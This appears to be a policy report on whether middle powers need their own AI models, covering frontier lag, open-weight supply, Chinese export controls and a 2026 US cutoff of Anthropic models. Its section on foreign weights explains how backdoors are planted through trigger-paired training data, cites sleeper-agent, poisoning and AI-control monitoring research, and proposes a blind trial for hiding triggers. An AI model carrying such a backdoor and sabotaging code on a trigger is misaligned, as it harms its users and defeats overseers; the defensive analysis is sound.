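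Mistral claims that Large 4 is the best open-weight coding model, based partly on FrontierCode, where it reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis got 28% from a version of the DeepSeek model at its highest reasoning setting, so the ranking depends on the version and reasoning setting tested. Test scores also leave out running costs, which LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the biggest weakness of the Large 4 preview.

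We can still put rough limits on Large 4's lag. When Mistral released the weights on 29 October, the frontier had passed Kimi K3's level nearly eight months earlier. Large 4 trails the leading Chinese open models overall, so if it is no better than Kimi K3, its lag is at least that long. It is presumably better than Medium 3.5, whose level the frontier had reached 22 months earlier, so its lag is presumably shorter than that. A fair guess is somewhat over a year for general ability, and perhaps less for coding.

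Epoch AI's September data include no South Korean, Japanese or Indian models. Epoch AI focuses on models that might be at the frontier and requires results on at least four tests, so it can easily leave out a model built for local languages. South Korea's best model, from Motif, is probably not far from Mistral's best. Kan and colleagues rated it the best open model from outside China before Mistral's Large 4 appeared, which puts it behind the leading Chinese models and so at least several months behind the American ones. Japan's Noetra is only months into its research, and India's Sarvam has no comparable score.

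The United Arab Emirates is on Epoch AI's list, with older models. Its state-backed Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B in September 2023. Epoch AI gives it 111.7 points, 14 fewer than GPT-4, which was then six months old. The institute's next model on the list, the much smaller Falcon 2 11B, scored lower. A government can fund one respectable model and then stop competing without announcing it.

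### Why following is cheaper than leading

A follower can spend far less than a leader because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the fall at about sixfold a year. If the leader needed an amount of compute C, a follower t months later needs

C / 6^(t/12).

Matching the leader's model takes a sixth of the computing after 12 months and one thirty-sixth after 24. If the leader spent $360 million on computing for a training run, matching it would cost $60 million a year later and $10 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

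The fall comes from better model designs, cleaner data and better training recipes. Many of these become public, and rivals can learn what is possible even from a closed model. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning greatly improves it. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and explained how it had made the model. Small models benefit too. Simon Willison, in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, marvelled at a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that scored within a point of one with 1.7 trillion, though this was on the older, mostly public version of the index.

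Distillation saves the follower more money. In strict distillation, a developer trains its model to copy the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each possible next word, which requires access to the stronger model's inner workings. A rival usually has only the stronger model's finished answers. It can train its own model on those answers, or have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning. Either way, the follower pays a small fee for guidance that the leader spent a great deal to develop. Anthropic has traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained.

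Epoch AI's compute estimates suggest that distillation helped Kimi K2.5. They put its training at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, it should have fallen only a little over twofold in that time. Distillation could explain the rest of the difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

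A government that buys chips can match an older model with less compute only if its researchers know the newer methods. Mistral's November 2024 update to its Large 2 model came 20 months after GPT-4 and scored only three points higher, with about the same training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. A month later, DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher than Mistral's model with about a sixth of the compute.

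### What could widen the gap

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Mistral's 4,000 chips ran at a third of their rated speed for two months, Large 4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that figure.

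This helps followers only up to a point. If the leaders' advantage lies in methods, and they stop publishing them, followers can't catch up just by buying more chips. Finding new methods also takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A middle power may be able to afford one training run like Anthropic's but not the thousands of trials that came before it, and the leaders' own AI now helps with those trials.

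The leaders can also close off distillation by checking customers more strictly, as Anthropic already does, and by hiding their models' reasoning. A state-backed laboratory in an allied country has an extra reason to be careful, because if it were caught distilling, its government could lose the access it is trying to negotiate. The leaders also keep their most useful training data private, including the tasks they pay experts to write and what they learn from customers about where their models fail.

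Some of the lead is in models that the public cannot use yet. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates Mythos Preview at 161 points, and the best public model in late February had 156. A comparison of public releases that month would have missed about four months of progress. Followers have unreleased models too, but according to the article, Chinese companies probably test for safety less thoroughly and so release sooner, which may hide another month of the American lead.

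### Signs that the gap is growing

A national model can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since then. A country that stayed exactly a year behind throughout would have seen its gap in points more than double.

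Measured in months, the Chinese lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1, but not steadily. It was about one month in January 2025, nearly seven that November and just over four for Kimi K3. Mistral's lag looks worse, rising from three and a half months in July 2024 to 16 in April 2026. Some of that is the company's choice, since it did not try to make Medium 3.5 as large as it could. A general score for Large 4 will show how much of the gap Mistral has closed.

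The trend line for Chinese developers reaches Mythos Preview's 161 points around 7 March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch, with a 90% range that ends on 18 June. If no Chinese model reaches 161 by 18 June, the gap is widening faster than the trend implies. A single company staying in front for a long time would be another warning, because it would suggest that its methods had stopped spreading. GPT-4 led for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months.

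The simplest way for a national programme to check its lag is by the date it matches a given frontier model. Fable 5 reached 162 points in June 2026, so a country that accepts a two-year lag needs an equally good model by June 2028, the month Noetra expects to switch on its main data centre.

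## Whether foreign models that anyone can download make a national one unnecessary

A government that accepts a lag of one or two years has to explain why it does not download something better. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, while Mistral's Large 4 probably trails it by more than a year. The national model is therefore worse on general ability. It gives no extra protection against a sudden cut-off, because a ministry can run either model on its own machines. It also costs far more. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fit on a single hard drive, and although the chips to run it are expensive, a national model needs chips too.

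Anthropic sells closed models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it (*Our position on open-weights models*, 2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an American company that develops open models, compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning.

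Many governments already build on foreign weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index that Chavez helped compile for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In January 2026 the index listed 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both.

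The objection therefore applies to projects that train a model from scratch. Their defenders reply that good open models may stop being released, that foreign models may have dangerous hidden behaviour, and that only people who train models know how to maintain them.

### Whether the supply will last

American companies made nearly two-thirds of the models that the adapted projects started from. Meta's Llama alone accounts for 14 of 36 cases, so Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed affects more of these projects than anything Beijing has done. Meta still releases smaller models, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives one of them, Muse Glimmer, as an example of a model that runs on a personal device. American technology companies also defended open weights in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July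 2026), but a company gives up much less revenue by signing a letter than by giving away a model it could sell.

Chinese developers have also wavered on releasing their models openly. Alibaba kept two Qwen models closed earlier in 2026, but by October it had published a version of its very large Qwen3.8-Max. In early July, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to bar public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the controls that Washington had placed on Anthropic's models a month before and had already lifted. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, in a speech at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged the audience to encourage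 open source and also called for monitoring and early-warning systems.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model is restricted if it meets any one of several tests: its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how it leaves the country. The table is based on the ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

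| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights or the method | No control |
| Publishes a restricted model as open source | Licence, which the ministry issues automatically |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |
| Serves a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |

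Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are both over the size limit but are exempt because they are already public. Future models of that class would need the automatic licence. The ministry promises that this will be a formality, and it may well be, but the requirement would let officials block a single release without writing a new rule. Because the top-ten test moves with the frontier, the restricted class will always contain the Chinese models that a foreign government would most like to have. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that China, like the United States, may come to favour friendly countries.

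Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written that October, saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. Catherine Thorbecke was less alarmed in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluding that Beijing is not stopping the release of open models but is making clear that it could. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still free to download while the draft was out for comment.

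China also has reasons to keep publishing its models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to tune their products for. It also exploits a gap in American law, which has no tools for regulating weights once they are public. They expect Beijing to allow the free release of basic models, review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Some of these reasons apply mainly to a country that is behind. If China caught up, it would have less to gain from giving its best models away, so the supply looks safest while Chinese models trail the frontier.

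### How a frozen copy ages

If the supply of open models stopped, every country would keep the models it had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* both point out that a developer cannot recall published weights. Both raise this as a warning about misuse, but it is the main attraction of open models for a country that fears being cut off.

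The copy would go on doing whatever it did before, while the frontier moved on. If it is L months behind when the supply stops, it is L + t months behind t months later. A national programme that holds its lag at N months overtakes the copy once

t > N − L.

The frontier reached Kimi K3's general level in March 2026, so a copy a ministry downloads this December starts nine months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in cyber work, as Hedlin reports. The last row of the table is based on yearly national releases, which lag the frontier by an average of 18 months.

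| Months behind the frontier | When supply stops | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, general ability | 9 | 21 | 33 |
| Best open model, cyber work | 4–7 | 16–19 | 28–31 |
| National model with a steady lag | 18 | 18 | 18 |

On these figures, the frozen copy is better than the national model for the first nine months, or for about a year in cyber work, after which the national model is better. By then the frozen copy would be far behind the frontier. In September, Kimi K3 was 9 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's scale. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, a frozen copy of Kimi K3 will be 23 points behind in September 2027 and 37 points behind a year later.

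Assuming a steady 18-month lag favours the national programme, though. Teams like Mistral and Motif learn from what Chinese laboratories publish, so if those laboratories stopped publishing, the national lag would probably grow too. A competent team can also improve the frozen copy with new data and more reinforcement learning, which improved Large 4 noticeably within weeks. If foreign releases stop, the best response may be to turn the last good download into a national model, but a government would need to have already employed people who can do that.

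The US government could also make downloaded Chinese models harder to use. In July, according to reports that Amodei cites, some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposes such bans. A ban might force a Korean bank with a New York branch to stop using a model that still worked well.

### Hidden behaviour in foreign weights

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a ministry, appears in the model's input. Whoever trains the model can plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with that behaviour. A coding assistant could then write flawed code for one country's electricity company and sound code for everyone else.

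Inspectors cannot look for a backdoor as they would in ordinary software, because the weights are billions of numbers and no single line contains the instruction. They also cannot try every trigger, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a trigger of only five fragments has 10^25 possible forms.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that such behaviour can survive the usual safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and safety training did not stop them from doing so. In a related experiment, training against the bad behaviour taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A few months later, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, by some of the same researchers, found that a simple test of the models' internal activity detected almost every case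 in which they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves and had not tried to hide them from the test. In theory, a determined attacker can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal.

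None of this work shows that a widely used Chinese model contains a planted backdoor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. Just Security (2026) sums up their findings as serious security weaknesses, poor safeguards and political slant. One DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and scams. Anyone can find these faults by testing. The closest finding to a trigger in a real model came from the security company CrowdStrike. It reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet, and suggested that this might be an accident of training.

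Many governments seem willing to take the risk. Chavez found that four national projects adopted Qwen as a base in 2025, three of them in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, both important American partners. The risk seems reasonable for a translation service but not for a power grid's control software, where the harm from one successful trigger could outweigh the benefit of years of slightly better code.

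Even there, countries don't all need to train their own models to avoid the danger. A Danish ministry that distrusts Chinese weights can download Mistral's, and 43 of the 50 projects in the CNAS index release their weights or plan to. A few trustworthy developers could serve a whole alliance, though each government would then be tempted to let the others pay. Training from scratch doesn't fully protect a country either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents in the training text were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and a national team that trains on the open web could pick up that many poisoned documents without noticing.

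A country could use its own model to monitor a stronger Chinese one that it does not trust. In *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2023), a trusted model checked a more capable model's code for sabotage and passed the most suspicious pieces to human reviewers. The monitoring model has to be trustworthy and reasonably competent, but it can be a year or two behind the frontier.

### Who can repair a downloaded model

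The argument from skill is easy to overstate, because post-training can change most of what a ministry would want to change in a downloaded model, such as its command of a local language or its refusal to answer certain questions. The American search company Perplexity had never built a frontier model from scratch when, in 2025, it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese version avoided. The 19 projects that adapted an open-weight model needed similar skills.

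Developers of open-weight models usually do not release their training data, however. A team that finds a fault in a downloaded model can train over it but, unlike the original developer, cannot trace it to the text that caused it. Building a successor also takes experience of pre-training, which fine-tuning does not provide. That experience is worth keeping, but Motif's example suggests that keeping it need not cost billions. It is a good reason to have a small laboratory that trains a new model every year or so, but a weak reason for a programme on the scale of South Korea's or Japan's.

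Mistral is now on both sides of this dispute. On 11 August 2026, eleven weeks before it released Large 4, it announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that its platform would offer other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It said customers now combine several models and want to choose among them without moving their work elsewhere. Two months later, its chief executive warned that applications running on Chinese models would damage Europe's trade balance.

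The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The weights of GLM-5.2 are free, so a customer who runs it on Mistral's machines pays a European company for the computing. If China stopped publishing, Mistral could go on serving the last version, and its engineers could improve it. But by offering the model, Mistral, Europe's leading developer, also concedes much of the objection, because it evidently thinks some customers will prefer a Chinese model to its own. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, published a further warning based on telecoms, where cheap equipment helped Chinese suppliers enter the market. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. Open weights carry less of that risk when a local company runs them on hardware from several sources.

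### What would settle the matter

China's next releases will be the best evidence of whether the supply of open models will continue. In October Moonshot had yet to publish the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers still publish the weights of their best models within weeks of launch after the final controls take effect, the risk of losing supply will justify very little spending on a national model. Even one refused or long-delayed licence for a leading model would justify much more.

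A blind trial would help show how well inspectors can find backdoors. One group, knowing how the inspectors work, would plant triggers in a model of Kimi K3's size and try to keep them from being found. Other groups would then inspect the model. If they found nearly all the triggers, most of the security case for training a model domestically would disappear, at least until attackers improved.

The value of pre-training experience is the easiest to test. A government could give the same downloaded model, chips and budget to two teams, one that has trained models from scratch and one that has only adapted them, and compare the results after six months. South Korea, which has already dropped several teams from its competition, could run this trial next year.

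## Which government and business tasks need the best model

In everyday work, as with the five dangers, the value of a trailing model depends largely on whether there is an opponent. Translating a pensioner's letter is a threshold task because there is no opponent. Once the translation is accurate, a better model adds almost nothing, and it doesn't matter which model other pension offices use. Share trading is a relative task because a firm profits by spotting a wrong price before its competitors do. A firm using last year's best model will therefore earn little from it if everyone else has this year's.

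One formula can describe both. The share of the possible value that a user gets from a model of quality q is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(q − m))),

where m is the quality that yields half the value and k measures how steeply value rises around that point. For a threshold task, m stays put. For a relative task, m is the quality of the rival's model, so it rises as fast as the frontier does.

The best model scores 166 on Epoch AI's scale. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a model 18 months behind scores about 145. Suppose that GPT-4, which scores 126, gave a translation office half the benefit it could hope to get from AI, and that k is 0.1.

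| Share of the possible value | 18 months behind, now | 18 months behind, a year from now | Frontier model, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold task | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| Contest with a rival that has the best model | 11% | 11% | 50% |

The value of k is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The disadvantage of a steady lag shrinks each year in a threshold task, because both models end up far above the requirement, but stays the same in a contest.

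Only the newest models can do some threshold tasks, so users of an older model have to wait. A ministry whose model is 18 months behind the best one can rewrite its old payroll software only 18 months later, and it loses the savings from that period. The table classifies some common tasks by judgement rather than measurement.

| Task | What its value depends on | What an 18-month lag costs |
|---|---|---|
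| Translating routine letters, searching archives | Accuracy, to a standard that hardly changes | Almost nothing |
| Reading and sorting application forms | Accuracy, until applicants forge documents with AI | Little at first, more as the forgeries improve |
| Rewriting an old payroll system | Whether a job of several hundred steps works at the end | Delay, or more staff time for checking |
| Auditing a multinational's taxes | How good the company's advisers and their models are | Lost revenue for as long as the lag lasts |
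| Discovering drugs | For a company, who gets the patent; for patients, whether the drug exists | Much for the company, less for patients |
| Selling software abroad | How the product compares with rival products | Much, unless customers have other reasons to stay |
| Trading | Speed and judgement against other traders | Nearly everything |
| Intelligence analysis | What the opponent can hide or fake | It depends on the opponent's model |

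### Tests on professional work

The most detailed comparison of models with human professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a report or slides, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

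GPT-4o, from May 2024, beat the professional 12.5% of the time. GPT-5, released 15 months later, did so 39.0% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what such rates mean for an expert who tries the model first, checks the result and redoes the whole job if it falls short. If the model wins a share w of the time, the job takes on average

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time (a few minutes), R is the 109 minutes an expert needs to check the result, and H is the 404 minutes the expert would need to do the job alone. With GPT-4o the job takes an hour longer than it would without AI. With GPT-5 it takes about three-quarters of an hour less. Trying the model pays only if it wins more than about 27% of the time, so on expert work a lag of 15 months could turn a useful tool into a waste of time.

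The calculation penalizes weak models by giving no value to work that loses to a professional's. When experts re-examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. The calculation doesn't count the damage from those mistakes.

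Scores then rose quickly. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a score of 70.9% that December, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for a model released in April. If national models lag as far behind in office work as they do in general, a country eight months behind in December 2026 has a model that at least equals a professional 85% of the time, while a country 16 months behind, Mistral Medium 3.5's lag at release, has one that does so less than half the time. But the second country should reach 85% by August 2027. The leaders may also have little left to gain on these tasks, since the model just before GPT‑5.5 had already scored 83.0%.

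Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's tasks but compares models' work in pairs and gives the models chess-style ratings. In the usual version of that system, a model with a lead of d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has 1,866 points and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1,730, so the newer model should win about 69% of their comparisons. If two consultancies used these models, a client choosing the better work would usually pick the consultancy whose model was two months newer, even if both had done acceptable work. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind Opus 5.5, which is within the margin of error, though developers can train models for the tasks that OpenAI has published.

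GDPval leaves out much of what makes government work hard. Its tasks come with full instructions and don't involve personal data, specialised in-house software or conversations with colleagues, which make up most of the day in a benefits office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. On the tasks the study does cover, government was one of the sectors where the strongest models came closest to human professionals.

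OpenAI's evidence on trading and drug discovery comes mainly from customers it chose to quote. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the trading firm Jane Street reports clear progress over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its tests of trading intuition. Axiom Bio, a drug-discovery company, reported better accuracy with GPT-5.5 on its hardest tests. On OpenAI's own medicinal chemistry test, Astra scored 49.3%, only slightly above Sol's 47.4%. None of these results show how much more money firms would make, or how many more drugs they would discover, with a better model.

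### What customers choose

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models and easily switch between them. It publishes data on what its customers use. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analyzes these data, which cover just under 1% of the market. Closed models handled 80% of the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at about six times the price of open ones. But the best open models matched the best closed ones within three to six months, and many customers paid more for a closed model that scored lower than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to such alternatives would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

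Those customers may have wasted their money, or they may have been paying for something that benchmarks miss. Nagle and Yue cannot separate the possible reasons, which include the trouble of switching, trust in a brand and wariness of foreign models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the frontier models' most impressive gains don't show up in public benchmarks. Either way, a national model could struggle to win customers even if it were good enough for a task and cheaper than its rivals.

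Open-weight models seem to have gained share on OpenRouter since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, gives them 69.1% of the tokens in a more recent snapshot. If the wider market has moved the same way, many customers no longer think the best closed models are worth the extra money. But OpenRouter attracts developers who can switch models easily, unlike a ministry with a three-year contract.

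*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matched OpenRouter's figures with Artificial Analysis's index of model quality. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for models used in programming and 0.32 for those used in translation. Programming and legal customers moved to new models quickly, while marketing customers took longer. This is roughly what the two curves predict, since software companies compete on quality and a translation only needs to be correct.

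But a model well short of the frontier can still be new. The ten most popular models that December handled about 60% of the tokens, and none of them had been on the market in February. So at most about 40% of the tokens went to models more than about ten months old.

A national model 18 months behind the frontier at that time would have matched the best model of June 2024. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on the index, and the models that overtook it in the following months were only slightly better, so such a national model would probably have fallen short of even the translation average. Translators hardly needed the extra quality, but they got it because newer models were better and cheaper. The price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. A trailing model may therefore have few users in normal times, even for tasks it could do adequately in an emergency.

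The figures for stronger models may also overstate the need for them. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model. A firm that buys a strong model for its programmers will often use it for simpler tasks too, such as writing the office newsletter.

### Why most tasks are not most of the value

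A trailing model may not be enough even though about nine-tenths of use gets by without the very best models, because that share doesn't account for how much each task is worth. The most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. Even if the top tenth of tokens cost only ten times as much per token as the rest, they would account for 53% of spending.

Spending is an imperfect guide too. A tax office may pay a cent for a translation that would have cost €30 from a human translator, and the saving never appears in an AI company's revenue. Interconnects predicts that open models will capture more value in total than closed ones, spread thinly over many companies. Share prices offer weak evidence that the frontier creates most of the value instead. *AI Premium* found that companies whose shares rose and fell with AI use earned higher returns, and that the effect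 was large for exposure to closed, frontier-oriented models, but these returns may simply reward investors for taking more risk.

Long jobs favour the frontier more clearly, because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a job of n steps with probability p^n. A frontier model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete a 100-step job about 90% of the time, while a trailing model that gets 98% right would complete it about 13% of the time.

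| Steps in the job | Frontier model succeeds | Trailing model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 300 | 74% | 0.2% |

A user who asks single questions would barely notice the difference, but one who hands over a week's work would find the trailing model useless. The table's 20-fold gap in error rates is plausible for a lag of 18 months. If five points on Epoch AI's scale still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can manage, a model 21 points behind can manage tasks about one-eighteenth as long. In this simple picture, that means its error rate is 18 times as high.

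Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. If automatic tests let both models fix nine errors in ten, the trailing model finishes 82% of the 100-step jobs and the frontier model 99%. People can do the checking instead. If a clerk divides the job into ten parts and has the trailing model redo each part that fails, finishing the job takes about 12 attempts and 12 checks. A ministry can therefore make up for a weaker model with staff time if checking a part takes much less time than doing it.

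Test results mostly fit this picture. In GDPval, the models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Astra, the newer model, scored only slightly higher than Sol on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (96.0% against 94.6%). Its lead was much larger on AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications (41.4% against 18.1%), and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9% against 37.3%). There are exceptions, such as the coding test DeepSWE, where Astra gained less than two points.

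Users also come to expect more. In January 2025, half of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring above 0.30, and by the end of the year that threshold had risen to 0.44. Demirer and colleagues conclude, in a later version of their paper quoted in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, that firms respond to falling prices by buying better AI as well as cheaper AI. An Nvidia engineer who had early access to GPT-5.5 told OpenAI that losing it felt like "I've had a limb amputated".

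Some of this is habit, and people could go back to working as they did a year earlier if they had to, but some of it reflects a real change in the task. A court that receives ten times as many well-drafted appeals needs a better model to sort them than it did before lawyers had AI. In the formula, m then rises, perhaps at half the speed of the frontier, even though the court has no competitor. The requirements of many threshold tasks probably rise in this way, so a country with a steady lag shouldn't count on the gap in usefulness closing by itself.

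### How to measure what the frontier adds

A government could test how much of its work needs a frontier model. It would pick a few hundred finished jobs at random from several departments and have models 6, 12, 18 and 24 months behind the best redo them. Staff who didn't know which model had done what would record how long they took to bring each result up to standard. Each job would also need a money value that includes the cost of a serious mistake, since otherwise thousands of routine letters would outweigh one large tax case. For relative tasks, where the result also depends on the other side's model, two teams with different models could act as the auditor and the company's advisers on the same accounts, then swap models.

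A department could rely on the 18-month-old model if it provided nine-tenths of the best model's value across the department's work. If it provided only half, the government would have good reason to pay for access to a better model, even if most individual jobs had gone well.

The American ban on Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a quicker test. Researchers could compare companies that had moved work to Fable 5 with similar companies that used other models, looking at output, costs and missed deadlines before, during and after the ban. A large loss among the companies that had used Fable 5 would be strong evidence against accepting an 18-month lag, since they could fall back on models only a few months older. For the same reason, a small loss would not show that an 18-month lag is acceptable.

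## What keeps running when a foreign government or supplier cuts access

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the US government banned it, so we can learn only a limited amount from comparing companies before and after the ban. But the ban does show how quickly a model can become unavailable and who regains access first.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, which it offered mainly to vetted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day rather than sort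 its users by nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, or way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the flaws the jailbreak had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) points out that earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

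Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so the ban could have been part of that dispute. Two weeks later, though, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. About 20 organisations got the preview that began on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's other customers kept the models they already had but had to wait until 9 July for the new one.

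American users got Anthropic's models back first. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

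Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The order reportedly also affected the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. On 7 July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners" and said that alliances could not replace capability, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

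*Locked in*, a November paper from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, calls it "a realistic possibility" that critical British systems get cut off. But IPPR doubts that Britain could on its own control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, even with ambitious reforms. It recommends that Britain work with other middle powers to manage dependence on American frontier models. IPPR therefore shares the build view's fear, but its recommendation is close to the access view.

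### What users fell back on

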